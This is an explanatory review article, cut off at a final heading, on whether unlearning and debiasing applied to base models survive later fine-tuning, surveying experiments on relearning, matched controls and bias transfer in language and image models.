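# Why fine-tuning can undo unlearning and debiasing, and whether changes to a base model last

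## How models are trained in stages, and how to tell whether a change survived

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model for a particular use. A law firm might fine-tune a general language model on contracts, or a hospital on discharge notes, and get a useful specialized model for a small fraction of what the original training cost. Some developers try to make a model safer or fairer before they hand it on by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to lose knowledge it has already picked up (unlearning), or weakening its associations between, say, gender and occupation (debiasing). These are upstream interventions, meaning changes to a model or its training data before someone else adapts it. Fine-tuning can undo them because it adjusts the same internal numbers that they shaped. In some experiments the removed knowledge or bias comes back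 quickly, and in others it stays away. Durability is harder to measure than it looks, and is defined as the amount of further training an intervention withstands before its effect is gone.

### The stages, and who carries them out

A language model uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict which words are missing from a text or come next. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers do this in stages, and few publish what goes into each stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does, and its Olmo 3 models show the usual sequence.

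Models are first pretrained on general text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources including web pages and scientific papers. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter run on long documents. Midtraining has no standard definition, but Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use the word for a phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised material into the general data. The base model is the result of these stages, before anyone adapts it to a use. It continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

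Post-training teaches a base model to give good answers. The Olmo team had the base model imitate sample answers, then learn from pairs of better and worse answers, then practise on tasks where it was rewarded for good answers, many of which a program could check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. A comparatively tiny amount of training late in the process can therefore greatly change how a model behaves.

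One organisation usually does all of this, but downstream fine-tuning is often done by others. If the developer releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and continue training. If not, customers may still be able to fine-tune the model through the developer's service. Either way, the last person to train the model may not know about earlier interventions and may have no reason to preserve them.

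### Full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning and prompting

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a model with tens of billions of them, as MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) explains. Many builders instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a table of weights W with W + BA and trains only B and A, two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a "rank" (the width of the thin tables) of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

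Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the manual for a commercial fine-tuning service, reports that low-rank updates (LoRA) match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examined the models' weights and found that the two methods change them in structurally very different ways. Equal scores on a new task therefore don't guarantee equal effects on everything else the model has learned, and a durability result from one method needs checking before it is applied to the other.

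Many users adapt a model by writing instructions and examples into its input, called prompting, instead of training it. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons: too little computing power, data or expertise, or no access to the weights. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so findings about what fine-tuning overwrites may not hold for a prompted model.

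### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Unlearning began as a privacy problem. A person asks a developer to delete their data after a model has already trained on it. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, which the model should forget, and a retain set, on which it should perform as well as before. The obvious remedy is to train a new model on the retain set alone. Researchers treat this retrained model as the ideal and define unlearning by comparison with it.

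Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard formal version. Training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), so both retraining and unlearning produce a spread of possible models. An unlearning method succeeds if the two spreads are nearly the same. For any set R of possible weights,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

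and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε and δ at zero the match is exact; small values allow a small mismatch.

Developers settle for an approximation because retraining for each deletion request costs too much. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days for the pretraining, midtraining and long-document stages of their 32-billion-parameter model, mostly on 1,024 high-end processors, and estimated that the whole 56-day run cost $2.75 million. Unlearning methods therefore make post hoc changes, meaning that they alter the finished model after it has learned the thing to be removed.

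A model retrained without the forget set may still answer questions about it, because it can work out the answers from the remaining data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if the model would have handled every example in the forget set correctly without training on them, the right way to remove their influence is to leave the model unchanged. That may be enough for privacy, but it doesn't help someone who wants a model without knowledge of nerve agents. The right comparison for that purpose is a model that never trained on any example of the subject, including the many that aren't in the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this wider goal and call the narrower one "untraining", but most of the literature uses one word for both.

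*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that the field treats the retrained model as an "unquestioned" baseline, and would put the control of risky outputs first. By contrast, *Position* (2026) holds that changing a model's outputs, however useful, is not equivalent to unlearning. Putting output control first is reasonable enough for a chatbot behind a company's filters. But once other people can retrain the model, good outputs at release are weak evidence about its outputs a month later.

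### Bias in the model and bias in the application

Debiasing is hard to measure because "bias" can refer to the base model or to an application built from it. Intrinsic bias is a biased association measured in the base model. Extrinsic bias is unequal treatment of groups measured in the finished application.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, measured both for the same occupations. Their intrinsic test used short sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon". Let p be the probability the model gives to a sentence, and π the probability it gives when the occupation is blanked out, which corrects for a general preference for one pronoun. The bias score is

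log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he),

so a negative number means that the model ties the job to men. For the extrinsic test they fine-tuned the model to read online biographies and name each person's occupation. They then divided the share of surgeons with she/her pronouns whom it recognised as surgeons by the share for surgeons with he/him pronouns. If an employer used such a classifier to find candidates, a ratio below one would mean that it overlooked qualified women more often.

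A better score on a test of intrinsic bias does not guarantee a better score on a test of bias in an application. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no reliable correlation between the two across hundreds of trained models, although they studied word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than today's language models. A developer who reports a large fall in intrinsic bias has therefore not yet shown that the application is less biased.

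### The matched comparison

To test whether a change to a base model lasts through fine-tuning, an experimenter fine-tunes two copies of the model, one with the change and one without, on the same data with the same settings, and then compares them. The change has a lasting effect only if the two copies still differ. Because training runs also differ slightly by chance, the experimenter should repeat each run several times.

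Liu and colleagues' midtraining study is not about safety, but it illustrates the design clearly. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on web text. One copy, the control, continued on the same text, while others switched to various midtraining mixtures for the same number of tokens. Every copy then received the same fine-tuning on Python code. The study measured loss, a prediction error where lower is better. Over five fine-tuning runs, the control averaged 2.174. A copy whose midtraining data included 20 per cent code reached 1.888, so that early change survived fine-tuning. A copy with 5 per cent instruction data reached 2.174, the same as the control. Without the control, a reader who saw this last copy improve at Python during fine-tuning could easily have credited midtraining.

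Steed and colleagues ran the same kind of test on bias. They compared an ordinary base model with debiased, randomly perturbed and untrained versions of it, all fine-tuned on the same task.

### A model that never saw the data

If an unlearned model starts answering questions about the forget set after fine-tuning, the matched comparison doesn't show why. The knowledge may have stayed in the weights, and a little training brought it back (this is called relearning). Or the fine-tuning data may have taught it from scratch. To tell which happened, the experimenter gives the same fine-tuning to a second control, a model that never saw the forget set.

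*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the control matters. The researchers tested Phi-1.5, a small language model, on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was published, so it could not have known anything about these people. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of them, it did significantly better on held-out questions about others. The researchers attribute the gain to accidental regularities in the questions, which let a model score points without knowing the facts. In an unlearned model, the same gain would have looked like evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

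The control's expected behavior depends on the fine-tuning data. If the data contain the removed material, any capable model will eventually learn it, so the useful comparison is how fast each model does. If the data are harmless and unrelated, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that a retrained model should ideally recover nothing, so recovery by the unlearned model is suspicious. Feng and colleagues' result is a reason to test this with an actual control rather than assume it.

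In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a strict test of relearning speed. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by outputs alone, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. Both models then received up to 500 steps of training on Korean, at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment), and the bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the control learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean at about the control's pace. Since all three models' outputs had matched before the Korean training, the bilingual model's head start must have come from its weights. The experiment shows that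 hidden knowledge can survive near-perfect imitation, but not how much would survive in a large commercial model. The models had only 100 million parameters, and Korean made up half the bilingual model's original training data, a far larger share than dangerous material would in practice.

Comparing an unlearned model with a control does not always show that the unlearning failed. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) removed classes of pictures from image generators, then compared how quickly the unlearned models and a control retrained without those pictures could learn them again. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the unlearned model was slower than the control, which suggests real removal. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the unlearned model was faster.

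The control is expensive because it is the retrained model that unlearning was meant to make unnecessary. Researchers mostly build it for small models, or use invented facts that no earlier model can have been trained on. There is no general substitute for the retrained model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) finds that one can judge without it whether a model has forgotten enough when the forgotten facts cannot be inferred from the retained data, but that the method fails when they can.

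### How a before-and-after comparison misleads

This example uses invented numbers to show the danger. A developer tests models on 100 four-option questions about a removed subject, before and after fine-tuning each on the same related material. The last two rows show two possible results for the control.

| Model | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70 | 72 |
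| Unlearned | 30 | 55 |
| Never saw the subject, case A | 30 | 53 |
| Never saw the subject, case B | 30 | 34 |

In the second row, the unlearned model regains 25 of the 40 lost points after fine-tuning, but that row alone doesn't show how much of the gain is relearning. In case A, a control model with nothing to recover gained 23 points from the same training, which leaves 2 for relearning. In case B, the control gained only 4, and the other 21 suggest that unlearning had left knowledge in place. In both cases, the matched comparison shows a remaining gap of 17 points between the unchanged and unlearned models. The intervention therefore still has some effect, but the comparison doesn't show why the rest disappeared.

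Debiasing tends to look more effective than it is when nobody fine-tunes the original base model for comparison. Suppose a developer cuts a base model's intrinsic bias by four fifths, and the classifier fine-tuned from it recognises men and women at rates only 3 points apart. If the original model, fine-tuned on the same data, also shows a 3-point gap, then debiasing the base model did not narrow the gap in the finished classifier.

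### Where researchers disagree

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from evidence of this kind. Some reject the strong form of the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes in a base model pass into its applications, and argue that the fine-tuning data determine how fair the finished model is. Others argue that bias does carry over from the base model, and that debiasing can too. Among researchers who study dangerous or private knowledge, many think current unlearning methods hide what a model knows instead of removing it. Others conclude that lasting limits require filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the material.

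The disagreement is about three questions. Does ordinary fine-tuning, done for a legitimate purpose, undo an upstream change, or does only fine-tuning on the kind of content that was removed undo it? Does knowledge last differently from dispositions, which are behavioral tendencies such as toxicity or deception? And how durable does a change need to be, given who will train the model last?

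## The view that fine-tuning data decide how fair a model is

Many applications start from the same few base models, so a stereotype in one base model could appear in many products. Steed and colleagues call this worry the bias transfer hypothesis. In its strong form, a base model's stereotypes and other biased associations persist through fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished application. In its weaker form, the base model is the main influence on that harm. Even if both forms are false, a base model could still pass on some of its bias.

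If the strong form of the hypothesis is true, one repair to the base model would make every application built on it fairer. If it is false, each developer who fine-tunes the model has to look for bias in their own data and product. Steed's team tested the hypothesis on two tasks and concluded that the fine-tuning data matter much more than the base model. Their evidence is good for one task and weaker for the other, and one of their experiments fits badly with the conclusion.

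### The two tasks and the changes

The base model was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters. For the first task, Steed and colleagues fine-tuned it to name a person's occupation from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies that covered 28 occupations. They removed the pronouns from the text, so the classifier could connect a biography with a gender only through other words, such as "mother". They measured upstream bias with the pronoun score described earlier, and downstream bias as the recognition rate for she/her biographies divided by the rate for he/him ones.

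For the second task, the model learned to flag toxic comments by training on just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers tracked 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim". To measure upstream bias, they had the base model complete sentences about a member of each group, took the 20 most likely words, and used a separate sentiment classifier to score how negative they were.

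Downstream bias in this task is about false alarms. Take all the harmless comments that mention a term, and find the share that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic. Then divide by the share it wrongly flags among harmless comments in general. A result above one means that a platform using the classifier would censor people more often for mentioning that group. (The formula printed in the paper has the labels the wrong way round and would count missed toxic comments. The paper's prose and the slides of the talk that Steed and colleagues gave both make the intended meaning clear.)

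The team then altered the base model before fine-tuning. Some copies skipped pretraining and started from random weights. In others the researchers added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They also applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in which embeddings differ by gender and subtracts them. For an embedding h and bias directions v₁ to v_k, the debiased version is

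ĥ = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ,

where ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ measures how far h points in direction vⱼ. The standard strength is γ = 1. The team went up to 50, and also used negative values, which add bias.

Other experiments changed the fine-tuning data instead of the base model. In the biographies, the researchers rebalanced each occupation by removing biographies with the more common pronoun. In the comments, they removed some or all of those that mentioned identity terms, or only the toxic ones among them.

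### Changing the base model made little difference

SentDebias reduced pronoun bias in the base model. After fine-tuning, however, the model was still 1.3 times more likely to recognise a surgeon's occupation from a he/him biography than from a she/her biography. Across all 28 occupations, downstream bias without debiasing had a correlation of 0.96 with downstream bias after debiasing at strength 50.

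A correlation that high shows that the pattern across occupations survived, but not that the gaps stayed the same size, because halving every gap would leave the correlation at 1. The surgeon figure is better evidence about size, as are the plotted results, where the ratios stay mostly flat as debiasing gets stronger.

The copies with random weights are stronger evidence because they had no stereotypes to pass on. After fine-tuning, their bias across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with that of the ordinary model, though their accuracy was lower, at 80.4 per cent against 86.3. A model can evidently learn nearly the whole pattern from the biographies alone.

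In the toxicity task, the same comparison gave a correlation of only 0.64. Adding noise or skipping pretraining reduced the median bias modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. The comparison between models with and without pretraining is also less even here, because accuracy fell from 94.3 to 67.4 per cent without pretraining.

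### What the regressions found

In the unmodified model, upstream and downstream bias did go together. The correlation was 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause: the same culture produced both the web text behind the base model and the text used for fine-tuning. To separate the two influences in the biographies, they estimated

log(downstream ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (upstream bias) + β₂ × (share of she/her biographies),

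with further terms for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model. The share is the proportion of an occupation's biographies in the fine-tuning data that use she/her. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, β₁ should be larger than β₂. For toxicity they used a similar equation, with the proportion of toxic mentions of each term as the measure of bias in the data. The table gives their estimates across all the pretrained versions.

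| Task | Change in the base model | Goes with | Change in the fine-tuning data | Goes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Pronoun score falls by 0.3 (the effect of debiasing on "nurse") | Ratio 0.5% higher | She/her share rises by 10 points | Ratio 6.5% higher |
| Toxicity | Negative sentiment rises by 0.1 (one standard deviation) | False positives 3.7% higher | Toxic share rises by 10 points | False positives 6.3% higher |

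The results for biographies are strong evidence against the hypothesis. In the unmodified model, upstream bias alone explained 3 per cent of the variation in the downstream ratio. Adding the she/her share raised this to 50 per cent and moved the coefficient on upstream bias from 0.043 to −0.068, so the positive link that the hypothesis predicts disappeared once the fine-tuning data were taken into account.

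The toxicity results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Adding the toxic share raised the variation explained from 7 to 29 per cent, so the fine-tuning data clearly matter. But the coefficient on upstream bias barely changed, from 0.569 to 0.568, and it should have shrunk if the fine-tuning data were the common cause. The base model's bias therefore seems to have been linked to the classifier's errors independently of the data, though less strongly than the data were.

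### Cleaning the fine-tuning data barely helped either

Steed and colleagues found that changing the fine-tuning data mostly did not change the bias of a classifier built on the pretrained model, although it should have if those data decide how fair the classifier is. Downstream bias still correlated with the original at 0.94 after they balanced the pronouns within each occupation, and at 0.99 after they removed every toxic comment that mentioned an identity term.

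Removing all comments with identity terms, even harmless ones, gives the most informative result because the team tried it both with and without pretraining. The table shows how closely each model's bias across the 50 terms matched the ordinary pretrained model's.

| | Full fine-tuning data | No comments with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary model) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

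The pattern disappeared only when both sources were removed. A pretrained model fine-tuned on comments that contained none of the terms was still biased in nearly the same way. A model that had not been pretrained on web text learned much of the pattern from the comments alone, and even a small number of mentions was enough. A developer who removes only one source will see little improvement and could wrongly conclude that that source was harmless. The same applies to the debiasing experiment, which changed the base model but not the biographies.

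According to the researchers, RoBERTa learned from the web how people use these words. Their classifier labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. If people often use the word as an insult online, the model can treat it as a sign of toxicity even if it never appears in the fine-tuning data. In their talk, Steed and colleagues therefore advised developers to debias both upstream and downstream, and preferably to choose the data carefully at both stages. This advice is much milder than the claim that only the fine-tuning data matter.

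### Image models, where changing the data did work

Wang and Russakovsky found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) that modest changes to fine-tuning data can correct inherited bias in image classifiers. They deliberately built a biased base model by training ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They trained three control models to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all four models on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes, and measured how much more often the classifier wrongly predicted the attribute for one gender than for the other.

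The gendered base model led to more bias than the controls for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven. Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few images. With enough images, the gendered and control models became equally biased, at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

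To test a remedy, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned MoCo, a publicly available pretrained model, to spot bags under the eyes. They arranged the test images so that women made up 20 per cent of the faces with eye bags. They then varied that share in the fine-tuning data, either by choosing new images or by giving some existing ones more weight. In the table, accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a face with eye bags above one without them. The gap is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

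| Women's share in the fine-tuning data | New images: accuracy | New images: gap | Reweighted: accuracy | Reweighted: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the test) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Shifting the share by ten points cut the gap by about two fifths with new images, without visibly lowering accuracy. The results on COCO, a set of more varied everyday photographs, were similar but noisier. For chairs, moving the share from 20 to 40 per cent narrowed one model's gap from −0.024 to −0.002, while its accuracy stayed at 0.84.

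They also looked at bias from missing data, where a base model has been trained on only one version of a thing. Household objects look different in richer and poorer homes, and a model pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer parts of the world, recognised only 8.4 per cent of the objects in a more global collection called Dollar Street. A model pretrained on geographically diverse pictures recognised 13.1 per cent. Both were fine-tuned on 128 images, a tenth of them from Dollar Street. When the researchers raised that share to a fifth, the ImageNet model reached 21.7 per cent. Adding about a dozen Dollar Street pictures therefore improved accuracy more than switching to the diverse base model, although the comparison does not show how far the diverse model would have improved with the same pictures.

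### Why the two studies came out differently

How the data were changed probably explains much of the difference. Scrubbing removes examples, so a model that already treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity sees no harmless comments containing the word, and nothing in fine-tuning corrects the association. Wang and Russakovsky instead added more examples that contradict the bias, such as women with bags under their eyes.

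This does not explain why rebalancing the biographies failed, since equal numbers of men and women should also weaken the link between gender and occupation. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling changes how often words occur together but not the sentences around them. If biographies describe the work of female and male surgeons differently, including equal numbers of each will not remove that difference.

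The amount of fine-tuning data matters as well. Steed's team used over a hundred thousand examples in each task, and in the image experiments the effect of the base model had faded by a few thousand. Counts of images and biographies aren't directly comparable, but both findings suggest that a large fine-tuning set can outweigh the influence of the base model. A firm that fine-tunes on 500 examples has less reason to assume that its base model doesn't matter. *From Global to Local*, a 2025 study of bias in the image-and-text model CLIP, summarises the image results as showing that pretraining bias carries over only when fine-tuning data are scarce or biased, though in practice they are often both.

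The image results also have limits. The biases were simple links between one visible attribute and gender, or gaps in coverage, and Wang and Russakovsky expect stereotypes to behave differently. They also retrained every layer of the network, which gives fine-tuning the best chance of overriding the base model's biases. They think Salman and colleagues found biases that persisted even after fine-tuning on clean data because they froze some layers.

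### Whether the tests of intrinsic bias are valid

Much of this evidence depends on measuring bias in a base model well. If the measure is poor, a debiasing method can improve the score without removing the bias, and a classifier that stays unfair afterwards is little evidence about transfer.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues gave good reason to worry about this. They examined WEAT, the most common test for word embeddings. It scores a word w by its average similarity to a list of male words A, minus its average similarity to a list of female words B:

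s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).

WEAT then compares the scores of, for example, career words and family words. The researchers made some embeddings less biased than normal and others more biased, trained applications on them while keeping the embeddings fixed, and checked whether WEAT predicted the applications' bias. One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference), and the other detected hate speech. For coreference, they found a moderate positive correlation with one type of embedding and none with the other. For hate speech, they found no overall relationship in English and no positive correlation in any condition in Spanish. They concluded that nobody should use WEAT to judge progress in debiasing.

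Part of the trouble was that the two tests often measured different biases. One of the WEAT lists is about mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test is about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists drawn from the applications' own test data. For coreference, the correlations with WEAT had been between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists and rose to between 0.83 and 0.91 with the new ones. For hate speech, matching the words did not help much, and no correlation exceeded 0.33. Even where the match was good, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in coreference performance.

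The same sensitivity appears in newer kinds of model. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that one intrinsic measure's strong correlation with bias in applications vanished when the measure was computed on a different dataset. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models, including versions of GPT-2, and found mostly weak correlations between intrinsic measures and bias in applications. Using toxic words in one intrinsic test raised most of its correlations with the toxicity-related measures of bias in applications. The largest rise, from 0.21 to 0.91, was for gender differences in the toxicity of generated text, but many of the other correlations were still not statistically significant.

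Even a valid measure of association may be the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) imagine a country where southerners use "northern" as an insult and northerners never use the word. A program that detects negative opinions learns that "northern" is negative. Debiasing the word makes the program worse at understanding southerners and does nothing for northerners. Removing a bias in how a model represents a group helps that group as users only if its members use the word differently from everyone else. But fairness here means how well a system works for the people who write the text, whereas the biography classifier affects the people the text describes.

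These objections affect some of the 2022 results more than others. Steed and colleagues used the same occupations in both tests, which avoids the worst mismatch. Their result for models without pretraining needs no measure of intrinsic bias, because random weights contain no stereotypes. The objections most affect the debiasing result, which relies on SentDebias, a method that subtracts a gender direction. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had avoided such methods because they expected them to change the scores superficially and leave applications as they were. Even at strength 50, the base model's pronoun bias across occupations correlated at 0.87 with the original, which left much of the upstream pattern to be passed on.

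### Later tests on generative models

The 2022 experiments used RoBERTa, which has about one 250th as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3 model. The team tested only classifiers, in English, with two sets of pronouns, and warned that other tasks might give different results. Many developers now adapt generative models, which write text, and often do so by prompting. Sivakumar and colleagues found strong correlations between bias before and after this kind of adaptation.

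Two later studies point to pretraining as the source of a generative model's biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models on each other's instruction data. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured social stereotypes in more than 780 snapshots of models in training. The stereotypes appeared early in pretraining and stayed broadly stable through post-training. However, both studies used general-purpose fine-tuning and intrinsic tests, so neither shows what happens in a hiring or lending application.

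Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran the closest successor to the 2022 debiasing experiment in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi with two to eight billion parameters to give "women" and "men" equal probability when answering questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned the debiased and original models with LoRA to predict income, employment or credit risk. The debiased model had a smaller gender gap in 23 of 27 comparisons, so debiasing did carry over.

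Most of the improvements were small. In Llama, debiasing cut the intrinsic gap from 0.560 to 0.059, but on the income task, the difference between how often the fine-tuned model predicted high incomes for men and for women only fell from 0.308 to 0.303. On the credit task, the equivalent difference rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

Arzaghi and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning data by adding a copy of each example with the gender switched. On the income task, this left Llama's gap at 0.308. It reduced Phi's gap from 0.342 to 0.309, while debiasing the model before fine-tuning reduced it to 0.331. For these models, neither the base model nor a simple correction to the data reliably determined how fair the classifier was.

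## The view that bias and debiasing carry over from the base model

To debias an application, a developer usually has to know which groups it might harm, and often has to label examples by group or collect users' demographic data. Many small developers can't do this, so they would benefit from a base model that stayed debiased through fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) concluded that debiasing does carry over from the base model, though it is less effective than debiasing the application itself. Their evidence for this carryover is strongest when the later data closely resemble the data used for debiasing. Other researchers have since traced biases from base models into fine-tuned image classifiers, prompted language models and models trained to follow instructions.

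### Debiasing on one task and fine-tuning on another

Jin and colleagues used RoBERTa, the base model that Steed's team later tested. A classifier built on RoBERTa has an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small classifier head, which turns those numbers into a label such as "hateful". They trained both parts on one task with a debiasing method. They then replaced the head with a new one with random weights, and trained the encoder and new head on a second dataset without any debiasing. Any effect of the debiasing therefore had to come through the encoder.

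They tried two debiasing methods. Explanation regularization penalises a classifier for relying on particular words. For a word w in a text x, let φ(w, x) be the change in the prediction when w is missing. Training minimises

ℓ + α Σ φ(w, x)²,

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, the sum covers the listed words that appear in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For hate speech, the list contained 25 terms for groups of people, and α was 0.03. Suppose that deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowers the predicted chance of hate from 0.8 to 0.1. Then φ is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.03 × 0.49, or about 0.015. The classifier can reduce this penalty by relying less on the word.

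Adversarial debiasing adds a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts a sensitive attribute such as gender from the encoder's output. The adversary is trained to reduce its own loss, ℓ_adv, while the encoder is trained to reduce ℓ − ℓ_adv, where ℓ is the main-task loss. The encoder therefore improves at the main task while making the adversary's predictions worse. The paper's formula has a plus sign where its prose implies a minus. The team used this method for gender, where explanation regularization did not work, and tried both methods for dialect.

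They compared the results with two controls. One was RoBERTa fine-tuned directly on the second dataset. The other went through both stages of training without debiasing, which shows how much of any improvement came from the extra training alone.

### The Gab experiment

The clearest test used posts from the social network Gab, about 9 per cent of them hateful. The bias was again wrongly flagging harmless posts as hateful when they mention a group. The researchers debiased the encoder on one half of the posts and fine-tuned it on the other half.

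They measured bias on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting group names into templates. The score is

Σ |FPR_z − FPR_overall|,

where FPR_z is the share of harmless sentences mentioning group z that the classifier wrongly flags, and the sum covers all the groups. Lower is fairer. They also calculated a similar score on real Gab posts that the model had not seen in training.

| Training | Bias on template sentences | Bias on real Gab posts |
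|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.50 | 35.64 |
| Two stages, no debiasing | 17.67 | 37.44 |
| Debiasing first, then ordinary fine-tuning | 10.02 | 34.34 |
| Debiasing during fine-tuning | 4.82 | 18.68 |

On the template sentences, debiasing the encoder first achieved about 69 per cent of the improvement from debiasing during fine-tuning (11.48 points out of 16.68). But a third of that improvement came from the extra training, because the control without debiasing also improved, to 17.67. On real posts, debiasing the encoder first achieved only about 8 per cent of the improvement from debiasing during fine-tuning (1.30 points out of 16.96), and this 1.30-point gain is smaller than the variation between training runs.

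Jin and colleagues consider the template test the most reliable because it is the largest. The full Gab test set has only 1,344 posts, and this experiment used half of them. But debiasing during fine-tuning nearly halved the score on the same posts, so they were enough to detect a large improvement. The template sentences mostly test how the classifier responds to a group's name, which is what the penalty targets. Real posts surround the name with other words, and fine-tuning on the second half of the data may have taught the classifier to treat some of those words as warning signs. A platform moderates real posts, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what it would gain.

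### Other datasets and tasks

The team repeated the experiment with posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table gives the template scores.

| First dataset → second dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two stages, no debiasing | Debiasing first | Debiasing during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront → other half of Stormfront | 10.99 | 11.58 | 7.51 | 3.36 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.20 |
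| Gab → Stormfront | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 |

When the second dataset came from a different site, most of the improvement was due to the extra training. Debiasing added 1.77 points in one direction and 1.40 in the other, and both gains are within the variation between runs.

The results for dialect were uneven. Classifiers of abusive language often flag harmless tweets in African American English. In one test, the share of these tweets that the classifier accepted rose from 78.8 to 81.2 per cent when the model was debiased on one collection of tweets and then fine-tuned on another. Debiasing during fine-tuning instead lowered the share to 77.5 per cent at best. But when both stages used halves of the first collection, debiasing before fine-tuning did not help.

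Debiasing did not carry over to coreference. The researchers debiased a RoBERTa encoder on online biographies and then fine-tuned it to match pronouns with people. They measured bias as the gap in performance between sentences that match gender stereotypes about jobs and sentences that contradict them. The gap was 8.04 points when they fine-tuned ordinary RoBERTa directly, 10.54 when they first trained it on biographies without debiasing, and 9.27 when they first trained it on biographies with debiasing. Training on biographies had increased the bias, and debiasing reversed only part of the increase.

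A single base model for everyone would also have to address several biases at once, and attempts to do so gave unstable results. Debiasing for group names and dialect together worked when the hate-speech data came from Gab. When the data came from Stormfront, one version scored 21.25 on the template test after fine-tuning on Gab, slightly worse than with no upstream training. When gender was added as a third bias, one version produced nearly useless coreference models in five of six runs.

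### Why some of the effect lasts

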